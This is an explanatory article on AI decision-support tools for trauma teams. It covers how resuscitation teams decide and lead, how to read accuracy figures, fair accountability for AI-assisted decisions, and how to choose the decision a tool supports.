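# Designing AI decision support for trauma care that keeps clinicians accountable

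## How trauma teams make decisions and who answers for them

Trauma care is the emergency treatment of people with serious physical injuries, such as those from road crashes, falls and violence. Injuries kill about 4.4 million people a year, roughly 8% of all deaths, according to World Health Organization figures quoted in *Comparison of Pulse Palpation and Paramedic-Performed Doppler Ultrasonography for Assessing Distal Circulation*, a 2026 study of tourniquets. Bleeding accounts for some 30–40% of deaths from injury, and between a third and just over half of the people who bleed to death die before reaching a hospital. When a patient arrives alive, a team of doctors and nurses has minutes to decide whether to give blood, insert a breathing tube, operate or send the patient elsewhere.

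Researchers and companies are building decision-support tools for trauma teams. This software gives a clinician information, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a particular patient. The treating clinician (in the resuscitation room, usually the trauma team leader) weighs what the software displays, makes the treatment decision and answers for it afterwards. Whether this is fair depends a good deal on how the team makes decisions.

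### From the pre-alert to the operating room

Take an invented but ordinary case. A car hits a 34-year-old motorcyclist at a junction, and the ambulance crew suspect a broken pelvis.

The crew first decides where to take him. The nearest hospital may not have the surgeons he needs, and the nearest trauma centre, a hospital with specialist injury teams, may be much further away. Crews weigh the injuries against traffic and transport time, and they often misjudge. According to *Human–AI collaboration for prehospital trauma triage* (2025), a high proportion of patients end up in hospitals whose resources do not match their needs.

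On the way, the crew send a pre-alert telling the hospital what is coming. Alexandrino, Martinho and colleagues (2023), in *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma*, recommend a fixed order for it: age, time of injury, mechanism, injuries, signs and treatment so far. Based on that message alone, the hospital may prepare an operating room or activate its massive haemorrhage protocol, under which the blood bank sends large amounts of blood products at once. Buchanan and Perkins, in an abstract from the *London Trauma Conference 2024* (2024), suspected that the current alert system carries too little information to estimate whether a patient's blood is failing to clot.

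The paramedics then wheel the motorcyclist in and report aloud to the room. Javidan's paper on these handovers describes them as a transfer of accountability as well as of information. Surgical Safety Technologies, a company with a commercial interest in filming such cases, reports in a summary of 99 recorded handovers that the median length was 62 seconds, with two interruptions. In 42% of the videos, the hospital team began examining the patient while the paramedics were still talking. Nagaraj and colleagues (2023) found that the teams with the best teamwork scores had received somewhat more complete handovers, but this correlation cannot show that better handovers produced better teamwork.

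Much information is lost when crews hand patients over to the hospital trauma team. At one American trauma centre, reviewers watched films of major resuscitations and read the records of 96 patients, looking for 16 facts known to affect outcome, such as low blood pressure before arrival. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, the crews mentioned 473 of 1,536 possible items, or about 30%. Excluding the 483 items that did not apply to the patient, they passed on about 45% of the relevant facts. The hospital team then wrote down 70% of what the crews had told them. Hospital staff do try to get the missing information. In *Understanding the Information Needs and Context of Trauma Handoffs*, they asked clarifying questions in 40 of the 50 filmed handovers.

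The team then does the primary survey, a quick check for whatever could kill the patient first. It follows the order taught in Advanced Trauma Life Support (ATLS), a course that more than 50,000 clinicians take each year: airway, breathing, circulation, disability (mainly mental status) and exposure, which means undressing the patient to look for hidden wounds. In 2025 the American College of Surgeons added an "x" before ABCDE for severe external bleeding, which the team must stop first (*Trauma Care Gets Major Upgrade with Launch of ATLS 11*). Several people do these checks at once. Alexandrino and colleagues describe a team in which one doctor checks the airway, another breathing and a third circulation, and all report to the leader.

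The motorcyclist can talk, so his airway is open. His pulse is 118 and his systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures) is 104. An ultrasound scan shows fluid, probably blood, in his abdomen. A good leader has planned for this result before the scan finishes. Fluid in the abdomen points towards opening the abdomen, and fluid around the heart points towards opening the chest. If there is time, the team goes on to the secondary survey, a head-to-toe search for other injuries. The motorcyclist may then go to the operating room, a scanner, intensive care or, if this hospital cannot treat him, another hospital, which means another handover.

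Alexandrino and colleagues write that the surgical leader decides whether to operate, but the surgeon and the anaesthetist share decisions about how the operation proceeds. The surgeon may need to cut the operation short, stopping the bleeding and postponing the repairs, which surgeons call damage control. They share this decision because the anaesthetist monitors most of the signs that call for it (acid in the blood, falling temperature, failing clotting). Information is also lost in the handover to the operating room. In 43 cases that Surgical Safety Technologies summarises, this handover took a median of 36 seconds and covered an average of six of 18 checklist items.

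### Who leads

Trauma teams work in crowded rooms. *Dynamic Delegation* (Klein, Ziegert and colleagues, 2006) describes an American trauma centre where a typical team had a senior surgeon (the attending), a surgical fellow in an extra year of training, three to six residents (doctors still training in their specialty), an anaesthetist, a nurse and a technician. Surgical Safety Technologies cites a higher count, from a study of 77 cases in which a median of 17 people were present at the start and people walked in and out throughout.

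Klein and colleagues interviewed 33 members of staff and watched the treatment of about 175 patients. They first asked who the leader was, expecting an easy answer. Some staff named one person, but they disagreed about who it was. Most named the attending, the fellow and the resident who had admitted the patient. Only one of the three actively directs the team at any moment, and that role can pass to another within minutes. A fellow described the principle as giving juniors "enough rope to hang themselves but not enough to hang the patient". In one case, the attending sat about eight feet from the bed while the fellow ran the resuscitation. When the patient moaned, the attending got up, questioned the fellow, ordered tests and went back to his chair.

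If that fellow had decided against a transfusion while the attending sat and said nothing, the attending would in a sense have made the decision too, because under the unit's norms a junior leader's decision stands only with the seniors' open or silent approval. It can therefore be unclear who made a decision even when no software is involved.

Some trauma teams have two leaders from different specialties. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a surgical trainee and an emergency physician leading together at Children's National Hospital in Washington. *Leadership structures in emergency care settings* (Sarcevic and Marsic, 2011) identified five leadership patterns at two trauma centres, some with a single decision-maker and some with two physicians who worked in parallel or stepped in on each other. Leaders from different disciplines with different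 levels of experience often came into conflict, and care suffered. *Who should lead a trauma team* (Hajibandeh and Hajibandeh, 2017) treats the choice between a surgeon and a non-surgeon as an open controversy. Having an identifiable leader does seem to help. One study in the 2016 review *Leadership and Teamwork in Trauma and Resuscitation* found that teams with a designated leader more often completed the secondary survey and formed a plan.

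If a decision-support tool records only that "the clinician" accepted a recommendation, the record doesn't show which of two or three people accepted it or whether the others had seen the screen.

### Why the decisions are hard

The trauma team leader usually stands at the foot of the bed and listens as different team members report findings one at a time. The patient's condition changes in the meantime, so the leader has to make decisions without a complete set of facts.

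Blood pressure can also mislead the team. The blood-loss table in *Recent Advances in Prehospital and In-Hospital Management of Patients with Severe Trauma*, a 2025 review, shows it holding steady until a patient has lost about 30% of their blood, or around a litre and a half for an average adult. The motorcyclist's reading of 104 could be normal for him or the start of a collapse. Waiting for a second reading would help the team tell which, but *Getting out of the bay faster* (2024), a study of patients with low blood pressure at 19 centres, starts from the premise that minutes matter when someone is in shock from bleeding. Acting early is also risky, because transfusion and surgery can both cause harm.

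Alexandrino and colleagues write that people under stress fall back on fast pattern recognition, which works well for pressing on a wound. They want clinicians to pause and think deliberately before starting a transfusion or taking a patient to surgery, where pattern recognition works less well. *Decision support by machine learning systems for acute management*, a systematic review, reports that up to 8% of trauma deaths are preventable or potentially preventable, and that even experienced centres followed their protocols only 53% of the time. The review lists time pressure, inexperience, reliance on memory and poor coordination among the causes. Software might reduce how much clinicians have to remember. Whether it can do much about coordination is less clear, and another screen could make coordination worse.

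### Three kinds of tool

Rule-based tools apply criteria that people have written down. Two bleeding scores are simple examples. Researchers developed them from patient data, but a clinician can apply either by hand. The Shock Index divides heart rate by systolic blood pressure. The motorcyclist scores 118/104, or 1.13, and clinicians commonly treat values around 1 as a warning. The ABC score gives one point each for a penetrating wound, a heart rate of at least 120, a systolic pressure of 90 or less, and fluid on the ultrasound; two points predict a massive transfusion. He scores one. The Shock Index therefore raises concern about him and the ABC score does not. Because the criteria are explicit, the leader can see that his pulse is two beats short of a second ABC point, and can check and dispute either result.

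Statistical risk models, including those built with machine learning, use weights derived from past patients' records to estimate a probability, such as a 35% chance that a patient will need a massive transfusion. They can combine many more measurements than a person can and give a finer estimate than a rule, but clinicians often have much less insight into how the estimate was produced. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* (Bignami, Berdini and Bellini, 2026) reports on a review of 25 models for bleeding and transfusion, in which the better types outperformed both the ABC score and the Shock Index. Most of the studies had not tested their models on patients from elsewhere, and Bignami and colleagues judge that most AI tools in trauma care are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

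Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from large bodies of text. They accept a description of the patient in ordinary words and return an answer that reads like a colleague's opinion. They are also cheap. *Utilizing AI Decision Support Tools in Burn Resuscitation* (Tejiram, Hage and colleagues, 2026) compared them with Burn Navigator, a dedicated program for managing fluids in burns patients, partly because cost may be limiting the dedicated program's use. But fluent text can sound more certain than it should. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a 2026 intensive care study, a ChatGPT model broadly matched two experienced specialists in predicting a complication of brain haemorrhage, but its stated confidence did not reliably indicate whether it was right. The study tested only one model, in patients whose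 condition changes more slowly, so it is weak evidence about the trauma room.

### How to read claims about accuracy

Suppose 1,000 injured patients come through a hospital and 50 of them need a massive transfusion.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients who need the treatment whom the tool flags. At 90%, it flags 45 of the 50 and misses five.
- **Specificity** is the share of patients who do not need the treatment whom the tool leaves alone. At 90%, it correctly passes over 855 of the other 950 and raises 95 false alarms.
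- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alarms that are right. Here that is 45 out of 140, or 32%.
- **Calibration** is the match between estimated risks and what happens. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk turn out to need the treatment.

A vendor could truthfully advertise 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for this tool, yet two in three of the alarms the team leader sees would be false. At a hospital where 200 in 1,000 patients need massive transfusion, 69% of the same tool's alarms would be correct because a larger share of the patients need it.

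Research papers often report a different figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who needed the treatment above one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The better bleeding models that Bignami and colleagues describe exceeded 0.9. But the area measures only ranking, so it would stay the same if a model halved all its probabilities and the leader saw 15% where she should see 30%.

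All these measures also depend on knowing which patients really needed treatment. Two physicians at Children's National reviewed the charts of 28 borderline patients for Mastrianni and colleagues. Even with hindsight and no time pressure, they disagreed in four cases about whether the patient had needed blood.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to others and to accept the consequences. A person is responsible for an outcome if they brought it about with enough knowledge and control to be fairly blamed or credited for it. Liability is the legal duty to pay or face sanctions for harm, and it may fall on someone who took no part in the decision.

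Suppose a trauma fellow holds back blood from an injured motorcyclist because the AI tool displays a low risk, and the motorcyclist dies. The link that feeds ambulance readings into the tool had failed that morning, and a hospital IT manager knew but told nobody. The fellow is accountable and has to explain the delay at the hospital's review meeting. Much of the responsibility lies with the IT manager, who could have warned the team. A court may hold the hospital liable because it employs both of them. If nobody had known about the fault or been able to find it, there might be nobody who could fairly be blamed, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

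Bignami and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 article by Gauss and colleagues, report that current regulations do not clearly settle whether the clinician, the hospital or the developer answers for an error to which software contributed. The usual proposal is to keep the final decision with the clinician. But physicians whom Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation, especially one that stayed in the patient's record. That worry gives a doctor a reason, unrelated to the patient, to follow the tool's recommendation.

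A clinician's name on an order is therefore weak evidence that she made the decision herself. She may have known the main findings, had time to think and felt free to refuse the advice, or she may have had no realistic option except to agree. Which design choices let the clinician make the decision rather than just sign off on it?

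## When a clinician can fairly be held accountable for an AI-assisted decision

Whether it is fair to blame the trauma fellow for withholding blood depends on what she could know and do at the time.

In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) hold a person responsible for the consequences of an action only if she was free to act otherwise and a reasonable person could have foreseen them. A hospital can remove either condition without noticing. In their example, a national body endorses an AI tool, a hospital buys it, an insurer expects doctors to use it and a patient asks for it. The doctor may still refuse, but each of these makes refusing harder. A doctor can also lose the ability to foresee the consequences, as the fellow did when nobody mentioned that the ambulance link had failed.

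### Five conditions for fair blame or credit

Clinicians in a resuscitation room are free to act otherwise only if they have authority over the treatment and can reject the tool's advice without penalty. To foresee the consequences, they need relevant knowledge, time to apply it and competence with the tool.

Authority means that the clinician can order, delay or stop the treatment. A resident who follows a bad recommendation while the attending silently approves, as at the trauma centre that Klein and colleagues studied, shouldn't take all the blame. Software can also reduce a leader's authority. If a tool orders blood by itself and gives the leader 30 seconds to cancel, she can only veto the decision, and she may miss the chance if she is busy with the patient's airway.

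The leader also needs to know the main facts about the patient, and enough about the tool to tell when to doubt it: which findings went into the estimate, which are missing, and for which patients it performs badly. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor who uses a diabetes tool without knowing that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. He can't foresee the error, though someone else could have told him about it. The leader doesn't need to follow the mathematics. Doctors already use machines that interpret heart tracings without seeing how the software works. More explanation isn't always better because, as Smith and colleagues point out, a user can't absorb a very large amount of information. In a trauma room, even a single paragraph may be too much.

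The leader needs enough time to check the advice against the patient's condition and change the plan if necessary. Lawton and colleagues cite Tesla collisions in which Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact. The drivers were formally in charge at impact but had no time to prevent the collisions. A recommendation against surgery that appears as the surgeon picks up the scalpel creates a milder version of the same problem.

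Clinicians need practice with the tool as well as information about it. A leader may have read that the tool underestimates slow bleeding and still fail to recognise such a case during a night shift. Smith and colleagues support training but doubt it will be enough. A hospital buys the tool because it can find patterns that clinicians miss, so when its output looks wrong, even a well-trained clinician will struggle to tell whether it has made an error or found something she missed.

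To be held accountable fairly, a clinician must also be free to disagree with the AI's advice. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, says in a passage reproduced on the legal site Mondaq that doctors may face allegations of negligence if they reject good advice, and become the obvious target for a damages claim if they follow bad advice. Even a form that clinicians have to fill in only when they reject the advice can be a penalty for disagreeing.

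All five conditions come in degrees, and so does blame. A leader who had two minutes to question a bad recommendation is more to blame for following it than one who had five seconds. A missing condition doesn't excuse a clinician who is responsible for its absence, for example because she skipped the training. Credit works the same way. If a leader orders blood because the screen displays "transfuse", without knowing why, and the patient lives, she deserves some credit for acting quickly but little for her judgement.

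A designer can put the conditions to a prototype as questions, taking one treatment decision at a time.

| Condition | Questions to answer before anyone uses the tool | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who can order, delay or stop this treatment? Does the tool wait for that person? | An order goes out unless somebody cancels it |
| Knowledge | Can the leader see which findings the estimate used, how old they are and which are missing? Does she know where the tool performs badly? | The screen displays a number and nothing else |
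| Time | In a timed rehearsal, how long does the leader take to read the advice, check it against the patient and change course? | The advice usually arrives after the team has started treatment |
| Competence | Has every leader on the rota practised with the tool, including on cases where it was wrong? | Night staff and temporary doctors first see the tool during a real emergency |
| Freedom to disagree | What happens to a leader who rejects a recommendation and then has a bad outcome? | Rejecting advice takes a written justification, but accepting it takes one click |

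If the answer to any of these questions is unsatisfactory, the designer should change the tool or ask the hospital to change its arrangements. If neither change is made, the hospital should write down before launch who other than the treating clinician is accountable for that part of the decision. Adding up a score would be pointless because the questions come from an ethical argument and aren't a validated scale, and because good training doesn't put a leader in control if she has no time to think.

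### Should the clinician answer for everything?

Many clinicians would find these conditions too generous. Doctors have always relied on advice that might be wrong, such as a scan report, a laboratory result or a colleague's opinion over the phone. The doctor in charge weighs that advice and answers for the result, and spotting bad advice is part of the job. Smith and colleagues set out this argument before rejecting it, but it has strengths. When a patient is bleeding, someone needs to make the final decision and be able to explain to the family what happened. Clinicians also have codes of conduct and regulators who can end their careers, while software companies have no comparable professional regulation. In policies of June 2026, the American Medical Association similarly calls for physician oversight wherever AI is used in patient care.

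The comparison with a colleague has limits. A leader can ask the doctor holding the ultrasound probe how sure he is that the fluid is blood, and they can look at the picture together. Smith and colleagues argue that she can't question an opaque tool in this way. They make nearly the same objection to tools that display only probabilities, because people who trust a calculation over their own judgement may find a bare number as hard to resist as an instruction. Lawton and colleagues are more hopeful. They would replace recommendations with predictions of what each treatment would do, or with the data that most influenced the model's output, and they think clinicians would accept liability for decisions they understood and controlled. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because a prediction that the leader can check against the patient gives her more control than an unexplained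 "35%".

The main alternative is to share responsibility according to how much control each party has. The developer chooses the training data, and the hospital chooses whether to buy the tool. Both choose freely, with time to think, and can foresee some of the ways the tool might fail. Smith and colleagues argue that a company that sets out to influence treatment owes patients a duty of care, much as a clinician does. They also argue that a company has less reason to fix its tool's mistakes if it is never held responsible for them.

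Although the hospital usually pays when its doctor is negligent, the payment depends on a finding that the doctor was at fault, and she has to live with that finding. Lawton and colleagues describe clinicians as possible "second victims" of medical errors, who may suffer depression, post-traumatic stress and even suicide. Learning from the mistake helps some of them recover, but if nobody can explain why the tool was wrong, they can learn little except to stop trusting it.

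Distinguishing accountability from blame resolves much of the disagreement between these two positions. The leader explains what she saw and why she acted, and the developer explains why the estimate was wrong.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, the explanation may stop with the leader. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can wrongly hold a human responsible when that person had limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation. A column in The Observer applies the idea to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

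Lawton and colleagues make the legal version of this argument. In the usual arrangement, software turns a patient's electronic data into a recommendation, and the clinician either accepts it or replaces it with her own decision. A US government brief from AHRQ similarly describes clinicians as moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output, often with little insight into how the AI reached its conclusion. The clinician had no say in how the tool works, yet she is the easiest person to sue. Lawton and colleagues call her a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. (Lawton runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford and lists himself, under competing interests, as a potential liability sink.)

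These are warnings about what could happen. Elish worked from a few famous accidents and Lawton and colleagues mostly from legal reasoning, so neither paper shows how often clinicians take the blame for a tool's errors. Unlike the Three Mile Island operators, the trauma leader can examine the patient herself, and she may have good evidence that the software is wrong. If she ignores a patient turning grey in front of her because the screen displays a low risk, holding her accountable doesn't make her a crumple zone.

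*Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) found mixed views on accountability among 40 people at one NHS trust in the West Midlands. The study used individual interviews with 25 of them and focus groups with the other 15. Twenty-eight (70%) thought that clinicians should bear responsibility for patient outcomes, and 23 (57.5%) thought that accountability should be partly shared with developers or the institution. At least 11 people held both views, since the figures add up to 51. The views can be consistent, because someone can believe that the clinician has the main duty and that others have duties too. One doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" A developer wondered whether a badly prioritised patient would count as a user error or a fault in the algorithm.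 Half of the 40 warned about over-reliance on AI, and the same number wanted humans to review its recommendations. Clinicians also worried that the tools' logs were not part of the trust's process for investigating serious incidents.

The study provides little evidence about trauma teams. Its main breakdown of the sample lists 28 clinicians, six developers and six administrators. Of the 28 clinicians, 17 were laboratory staff, and only six were doctors and two were nurses. Another breakdown in the paper has 20 clinicians. About a third of the tools participants discussed were operational, such as dashboards for managing beds. Eighteen of the 58 people invited did not take part, and Nouis and colleagues suspect that junior staff held back in focus groups with their seniors. They interviewed no patients.

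### Responsibility gaps and diffusion

Sometimes nobody is to blame. Suppose a bleeding model performs badly in patients who take a certain heart drug. The drug came into use after the developer collected the training data, the hospital tested the model on patients who weren't taking it, and the team leader sees an ordinary-looking 8% risk. If the developer, the hospital and the leader could not reasonably have discovered the problem, this is a responsibility gap. If the hospital's review then blames the leader because she was in the room, she has become a moral crumple zone.

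Many apparent gaps in accountability shrink on closer inspection. If the developer could have learned about the drug by asking the hospital's pharmacist one question, failing to ask was a fault. Often someone could have found the problem months before the patient arrived, and an inquiry that covers only the ten minutes in the resuscitation room will miss that earlier opportunity.

Diffusion of responsibility affects how people behave before any harm happens. People may take less care when they share a task, because each expects the others to catch mistakes. The leader checks less carefully because the software has already checked, and the developer worries less because a doctor will review the output. In a crowded trauma room, a warning on a wall screen might get no response because everyone assumes someone else has read it.

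This makes sharing responsibility risky. It may be fairer to the clinician and also make her less careful.

### An experiment on dividing responsibility

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether telling doctors how responsibility is divided changes their diagnoses. Between December 2025 and January 2026, 105 licensed physicians took part on a Chinese online research platform. Liu and Wu analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, of whom 84 were 40 or under and 76 had used AI tools for at least six months.

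Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from questions for the Chinese medical licensing examination. For each case, they gave a first diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, they could revise their answer and rate their confidence again; otherwise, they went on to the next case.

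The groups, each with 24 physicians, differed only in what they read about responsibility. The "full responsibility" group read that the physician alone was responsible, and the "equal responsibility" group read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. When their diagnosis differed from ChatGPT's, physicians in the "dynamic responsibility" group got reminders of their accountability. A control group got no such intervention.

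| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Accuracy was 12.5 percentage points higher in the dynamic group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 4 to 21). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible had no detectable effect, although with groups this small it could have raised or lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points. The equal group was less accurate than the control group, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Physicians in the equal group also had confidence that matched their accuracy less closely, and that result is much less likely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

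The groups' first diagnoses were about equally accurate, so the differences arose after the physicians saw the AI's advice. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses at similar rates, and more often than those in the other two groups. Yet the dynamic group ended up 22 points more accurate than the equal group, probably because its physicians were better at choosing when to change their minds. Both groups also reported less mental effort than the other two and took less of the credit for themselves.

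Liu and Wu did not directly measure whether the dynamic group was more vigilant, nor did they measure how responsible the physicians felt. They suggest that diffusion of responsibility may explain the equal group's poor results, but say they haven't shown it. Since everyone could revise after a disagreement, a pointed reminder to check again might have worked just as well without mentioning responsibility.

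The confidence gap of 0.04 probably compares each physician's average confidence with her average accuracy. A physician who is wrong in 28% of cases could hardly average so small a gap case by case, unless she had almost no confidence in her wrong answers. If the figure does compare averages, the dynamic group knew roughly how often they were right, which is useful, but they may not have known which of their diagnoses were wrong.

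The numbers don't transfer to trauma. These physicians worked alone on written cases that had an agreed answer and no patient getting worse in front of them. Liu and Wu write that the simulation could not fully reproduce clinical pressure. The reminder also depended on the physician entering a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. A trauma leader rarely types in her plan first, and the software can't detect that she disagrees with it unless she does. A prompt would also take seconds of her time, and she might start ignoring it after a few weeks. When the physician and the AI made the same mistake, the experiment moved on to the next case. A trauma team would also need protection against these shared mistakes.

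A reminder at the moment of disagreement is still worth testing in simulated resuscitations. Hospital leaders may find the result for the full responsibility group more useful. A policy stating that "the clinician remains fully responsible" may settle who answers for a decision, but there is no sign here that it improves the decision.

### When clinician review makes the result worse

All these positions assume that a clinician who reviews the tool's advice makes care safer. In an August 2026 *JAMA* viewpoint, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla dispute this. Its opening, which appears online as Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that AI alone is likely to outperform physicians, with or without AI, at medicine's thinking tasks, including diagnosis, choosing tests and prescribing treatment.

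A made-up example shows how review could lower accuracy. A tool alone gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a leader alone gets 80. When the leader reviews the tool's advice, she corrects four of its ten errors but also rejects eight of its 90 correct recommendations. Together they get 86 right, more than the leader alone but fewer than the tool alone. Review improves on the tool only if the leader's good overrides outnumber her bad ones. This gets harder as the tool improves, because there are fewer errors to correct.

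Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a viewpoint that cites a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining humans with AI improved results when humans alone were better than AI, but adding a human made the AI's results worse when AI alone was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that physicians with AI did no better than medical AI alone. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, physician Rajiva Gupta cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the pairs beat both the clinician and the AI working separately.

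Emanuel and colleagues give two reasons to expect the problem to grow. Experts tend to distrust algorithms even when they know the algorithm is more accurate, and doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it. Emanuel and colleagues also expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows by 2030. Two of the coauthors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

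They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Some comparisons also seem to favor the AI. In one study of 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians couldn't consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A 2023 trial with real patients is more persuasive. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care.

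The physician Sumant Ranji makes the best objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, which is that doing better on a measurable task doesn't always make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. A hospital therefore shouldn't accept a high diagnostic score as proof of better care. The trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it can't show how AI would do alone.

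John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) accepts that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases, but thinks the viewpoint undervalues what else physicians bring to patients. Both replies are less persuasive when the patient is unconscious and someone must decide whether to give blood in the next two minutes, though the family may still care a great deal about who made that decision.

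The viewpoint's argument also depends on AI alone being consistently better, but most AI tools in trauma care are still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to Bignami and colleagues. "Alone" is also misleading here, because someone still has to examine the pelvis, hold the ultrasound probe, enter the findings and operate. A tool that depends on the ambulance handover will also miss whatever the crew leaves out.

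Even so, trauma leaders who are free to reject a tool's advice will sometimes reject good advice, and patients may suffer as a result. If a tool proved reliably better than trauma leaders at one narrow decision, requiring them to review it just so that someone could be held accountable would be hard to defend to those patients.

Clinicians can also be held accountable for limits they set in advance. Gupta describes UpDoc, a system cleared by US regulators in 2025 that gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the software works within them. A trauma hospital could similarly let software warn the blood bank whenever a pre-alert crosses a limit that its senior surgeons have agreed. The surgeons would then answer for that limit, and they would have weeks to study the evidence and debate it, whereas the team leader at the bedside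 has a minute or two.

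## Choosing the decision to support, its owner and the alert threshold

Senior surgeons can answer for a limit they set in advance only if they know which decision it applies to. "Predict bleeding in trauma patients" is too vague, because a paramedic, a blood bank technician and a surgeon could each act on that prediction differently and at different times. The hospital should write down which decision a tool will support before anyone builds or buys it.

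### Writing a decision statement

A decision statement is a sentence that names the patient, the decision-maker, the moment and the alternatives. For the motorcyclist's hospital, it might read:

When an injured adult may be bleeding heavily, the trauma team leader decides within five minutes of the patient's arrival whether to activate the massive haemorrhage protocol, give two units of blood and reassess, or give no blood yet and keep monitoring.

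"An adult" excludes children, whose normal pulse and blood pressure are different. "Within five minutes" excludes any model that needs a laboratory result that takes 20 minutes. Because the leader is named, the designer knows who has to see the output, and a hospital like the one Klein and colleagues studied has to settle whether "leader" means the fellow giving orders or the attending watching from a chair. The list of alternatives matters most, because if it contained only "transfuse" and "don't transfuse", the tool couldn't support a leader who wants to give a borderline patient a little blood and then reassess.

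Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) report in *The risks of risk assessment* that papers presenting new prediction models rarely specify how the predictions should support treatment decisions, and that reporting guidelines don't require them to. They want developers to name the treatment decision before building the model.

Sometimes the exercise shows that the hospital doesn't need a prediction. If leaders already recognise the bleeding patients but the blood takes 15 minutes to arrive, the hospital should deliver the blood faster.

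### Four decisions compared

| Decision | Who decides, and when | Alternatives | Main difficulty for a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field triage | The ambulance crew, at the scene | Nearest hospital; a trauma centre further away; a helicopter | The crew has few measurements and can't easily turn round later |
| Transfer from a rural hospital | The emergency doctor there, soon after arrival | Call a trauma centre now; do more tests first; keep the patient | Another hospital has to accept the patient, and an ambulance has to be free |
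| Activating a transfusion protocol | The trauma team leader, on the pre-alert or at arrival | Activate; give a few units and reassess; wait | Records show who received blood, which is different from who needed it |
| Damage-control surgery | The surgeon with the anaesthetist, during the operation | Stop the bleeding and postpone repairs; finish the repairs now | Much of the evidence is what the surgeon sees and feels, which the software never receives |

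"Triage" can refer to more than one decision. University at Buffalo (2026) describes a study in which a language model interpreted ambulance crews' calls, with triage accuracy comparable to that of trauma staff. When staff saw the model's output, their odds of correcting a wrong decision tripled. Those staff were choosing a triage level from the call, whereas a crew at the roadside chooses where to take the patient. A hospital would also need to know how often staff changed a correct decision after seeing the output, which the tripled odds don't measure.

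The transfusion protocol is probably the best of the four for a first tool. The leader can examine the patient while she considers the advice. If she activates the protocol unnecessarily, she can phone the blood bank and cancel, though this would still waste some staff time and perhaps some blood.

Damage-control surgery is the worst candidate. When a surgeon cuts an operation short, the patient will need another one, and past decisions to do this may be a poor guide to future ones. *Improving Acute Care Surgery with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a quality improvement project that aimed to reduce damage-control surgery on the abdomen. If surgeons now think they used to do too many of these operations, a model trained on the old records would recommend too many as well.

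### Predicting an outcome and estimating what treatment would change

Imagine two patients. A man with a devastating head injury has a 70% risk of dying whether or not he gets blood. A woman with a torn spleen has a 20% risk without blood and an 8% risk with it. A model that predicts death ranks the man first, but blood would lower the woman's risk by 12 percentage points and his by none. What the leader wants to know is this difference, for one patient with one set of findings:

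benefit of blood = risk of death if the team withholds it − risk of death if the team gives it

An ordinary risk model estimates neither of the two risks. Van Geloven and colleagues explain that if its developers ignored treatment when they built it, the model estimates the risk under whatever care the patients in its data received. They describe a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia, which its developers hoped would identify patients who could safely stay at home. It rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had been treating them intensively, which had kept them alive. Sending them home because of the low estimate would have deprived them of the treatment that kept their risk low.

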